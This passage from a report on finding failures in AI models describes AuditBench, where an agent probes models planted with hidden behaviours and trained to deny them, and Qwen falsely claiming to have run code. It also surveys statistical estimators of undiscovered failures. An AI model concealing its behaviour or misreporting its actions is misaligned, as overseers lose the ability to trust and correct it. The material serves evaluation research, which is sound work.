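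Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then using one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

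The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The agent had 16 runs at each target with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus test conversations produced by Petri | 30.9% |
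| Chat, plus a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the target plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked because another model wrote a varied batch of prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Agents often didn't use them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, they never tried it.

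Extra tools could also distract the agent. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent with Petri's conversations identified the model that gives in to mistaken users, up from 17 with chat alone. But in the runs with a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37, partly because it relied on Petri's conversations and asked fewer questions of its own.

Like the programmers in 1985, the agent sometimes overlooked evidence in plain view. One target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy and guessed wrong.

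Detection also depended heavily on how the team had trained the targets. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator can't assume the best tool will find 58% of real failures, because nobody knows which type of target those failures resemble.

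### Planted behaviours and simple failures

Most of AuditBench's behaviours are habits or loyalties rather than simple failures, because evaluators have to notice a pattern across many answers to recognize them. Inventing citations and agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong are the closest to simple failures.

The differences could make planted behaviours either harder or easier to find. They could be harder to find because the AuditBench models have learned to deny what they do, whereas a model that miscounts a list isn't hiding anything. They could be easier to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops during ordinary training. The scoring also counts only the planted behaviour, so the agent gets no credit for finding a natural failure.

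A planted behaviour may also not show up clearly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore screened AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B and, using criteria set in advance, selected seven that showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with the original Qwen. The 56 main targets, built on a larger Llama model, all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Before scoring a search method, an evaluator should confirm that each seeded failure occurs.

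Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger this, although an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that do. They then trained a small, random share of the adjustable weights on examples of the behaviour, expecting a model to learn faster if it already had the tendency. With 5% of those weights, Qwen reached 64% of the level that full training produced. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

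This method can reveal a behaviour even when nobody knows which prompt triggers it. But somebody has to name the behaviour to write the examples, so the method can't find a failure that nobody has thought of.

An older model with well-documented simple failures may be a better test. An evaluator could give Qwen 2.5-32B to people who haven't read about its trouble with odd-length lists and see whether they discover the problem. If several old models have 20 known failures in total and a method finds eight, its recall is 40%. With so few failures, the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%. This test has the same bias as HoF-Bench, because it includes only failures that somebody has already found.

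### The chance that the next test shows something new

For a new model, the evaluator has no list of known failures but can still estimate what remains. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sorts the failures into kinds, and 12 of the kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

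which here is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because each of the 1,000 tests can be treated as the next test for someone who has seen only the other 999. Exactly 12 tests would show that person something new, because each produced the only example of its kind. The estimate is slightly too high on average because someone with 999 tests has slightly more left to find than someone with 1,000. In a simulation with samples of 25 in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%.

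A single estimate can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. With probability 1 − γ, the error after N tests is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 16 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows the true chance to be as high as 17%, although the estimate is usually much closer to it. Guaranteeing an error of one point or less would take about 257,000 tests.

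The estimate also depends on how the evaluator sorts the failures. If the 12 kinds are miscounts of 12 different lists, grouping them as one kind, "miscounts a list", leaves no kind that turned up only once, so the estimate drops to zero. An evaluator should write down what counts as a new kind before looking at the results.

### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will often stop on a lucky streak. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it.

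Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1, and after each test multiplies the money by

1 + λ(u − z)

where z is 1 if the test showed a new kind and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is u or more, the evaluator doesn't gain on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it does reach $20, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is now below u.

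With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 tests in a row without a new kind. But a single new kind wipes out 99% of the money, which takes another 463 tests to recover. With λ = 0.5, it takes 601 tests in a row without a new kind, but recovering from one takes only about 137. Since nobody knows the best bet size in advance, Li and colleagues average over many sizes. They also average over many starting points, so that the many new kinds found early on don't spoil the result.

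They tried it on 5,001 real sessions in which AI agents helped people write software, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds. When they drew sessions at random, they needed an average of 3,045 to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an AI judge for most of the grading cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable check to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

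The bound covers how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do. A new kind of failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring barely affects the bound, even if that failure would be a disaster.

### Testing as the discovery of species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that software testers face the same problem as ecologists who count insects in a rainforest. Each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry almost all the information about the ones still missing. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of missing species as well as the chance of meeting one. If f₁ species turned up once and f₂ turned up twice in a large sample, the number still missing is about

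f₁² / (2 f₂)

Suppose 12 kinds of failure turned up once and six turned up twice. The formula gives 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 missing kinds. Together, the missing kinds have about a 1.2% chance of appearing in the next test, so each appears in roughly one test in a thousand on average. Ecologists treat the result as a lower bound, because a sample can't rule out a large number of even rarer species.

Böhme tested these estimates on the fuzzer AFL, counting each path through a program as a species. AFL ran for a week on a library that reads image files:

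| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The estimate at 12 hours had implied a total of about 6,400, which was too high but still correctly indicated that the search was worth continuing. AFL's inputs build on earlier finds, so they are not a random sample, which probably contributed to the error.

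The time since the last find was a much worse guide. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark, when many paths were still missing, and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, when the search was nearly complete. An evaluator shouldn't decide whether to keep searching based only on when the latest failure turned up.

The same method can measure gaps in the test questions. An evaluator can sort a sample of user questions by type and estimate what share of future questions will belong to a type not yet in the sample. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this to types that have appeared too few times for a reliable result.

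### Comparing two teams' lists

With two independent teams, an evaluator can use capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one team finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failures, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total:

total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

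The teams found 38 different failures between them (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain unfound. The overlap could have been larger or smaller by chance, so the plausible range for the total is roughly 38 to 61.

The calculation takes almost no extra work when two people are already testing separately, as in the best methods in Myers's experiment. When they pool their findings, they only have to keep their original lists and agree on which failures are the same. Counting two descriptions of one failure as separate failures lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

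The method assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. This is rarely true, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 40 failures that each team finds 70% of the time, and 60 that each team finds only 5% of the time. On average each team finds 31, with about 20 in common, and the formula gives a total of 49 instead of the true 100. The teams overlap heavily on the easy failures, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

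Using two AI models as the two teams is risky because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), several models searched a biology benchmark for known faults. All of them missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", even when they could read summaries of how AI agents had handled the questions. An evaluator comparing any two of those models' lists would have seen no sign of it.

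Teams with different specialities cause the reverse error. If one tests only images and the other only text, they may find just two of the same failures, and the formula would estimate a total of 300.

### When a test finds nothing

If n tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three rearranges the 3/q rule of thumb for finding a failure region. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 wrong answers a day from a product that answers a million questions daily.

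If one test in n fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures to 6.3/n.

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 70% of the errors in front of them, as Basili and Selby's testers did, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no observed failures becomes 3/(0.7n), or about 0.43% for 1,000 tests.

### Forecasting errors too rare to observe

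A model may answer every test question correctly and still have a small chance of getting some of them wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small chances to predict how the model will behave when it receives many more questions.

Researchers first estimate the probability p that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, either by running the question many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. They then take the ten questions with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest questions, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line to larger numbers of questions gives the forecast.

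Suppose the top 1% of questions have a p of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. If the line continues, the riskiest question grows worse as the number of questions increases:

| Questions asked | Forecast p for the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues mostly tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

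An evaluator could apply the same method to simple failures by running each easy question a few hundred times. The method works best for a failure that evaluators have already identified, such as miscounting, because the evaluator has to recognize the error in every run. The later questions must also come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they come from a different source.

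### Why the estimates can all be wrong together

Qwen 2.5-32B always counts a list of ten common words correctly, but with one more word it is wrong 95% of the time. Suppose two teams test its counting only on ten-word lists. The following estimates would not reveal that failure. After 1,000 tests, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is zero. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3%. A forecast would have no small error rates to extrapolate from. If both teams found the same five failures in other tasks, capture-recapture would estimate a total of five, with none missing.

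All these calculations extrapolate from the tests people ran, so they leave out any failure that no test could reach. A blind spot that the teams share makes their results look more complete. Böhme says that such estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can produce.

An evaluator can detect this problem by checking the estimate against questions from real users. If the Good-Turing estimate is 1.2%, the next 500 questions should reveal at most about six new kinds of failure. If 20 appear, the tests didn't represent what users ask.

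### The methods side by side

The yields in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only the figure for AI investigators measures recall, and it applies to planted behaviours. A method with a low yield can also make up for it by taking little effort per test, as happens when random testing beats careful testing.

| Method | Cost | Oracle needed | What the evaluator has to think of | Measured yield |
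|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of basic abilities | A few hours of a person's time | Known answers, or answers that shouldn't change | Each ability and each template | 5.5 bugs per person in two hours, against 2.2 without the list |
| Testing every case | Low if the cases are few | A program that knows the answer | The task | 374 tokens that ChatGPT couldn't repeat, from a vocabulary of 50,257 |
| Fuzzing | Very low per test | A crash, a calculated answer or an invariance test | Templates or starting questions, for language models | 12% to 19% of Unix utilities crashed or hung in 2020 |
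| AI test writer | Under 10 cents per test in ProbeLLM; more if the writer needs training | Answers worked out with tools, or a judge that people check | Starting questions and what to reward | Errors on 48% of valid questions with a reward for variety |
| AI investigator | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own output per run in AuditBench | A judge that knows the planted behaviour | Little, beyond choosing the tools | Found the behaviour in 22% to 58% of runs, depending on the tools |
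| Trained adversary | Up to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo | The result of the game | What counts as winning | Two serious flaws in KataGo |
| Crowd | About $1 per example in one project | Other people | The task and the payment rule | 33% to 44% of Dynabench examples exposed an error |
| Bug bounty | Payments, plus time to check reports | A person or program that checks each report | Which failures count | 200 reports for $7,400 at DEF CON in 2024; no figures for simple failures |
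| Reports from ordinary users | Reading time and small rewards | The user, or someone who reads the conversation | Almost nothing | 45 of 194 ChatGPT conversations fell short, few of them through simple failures |
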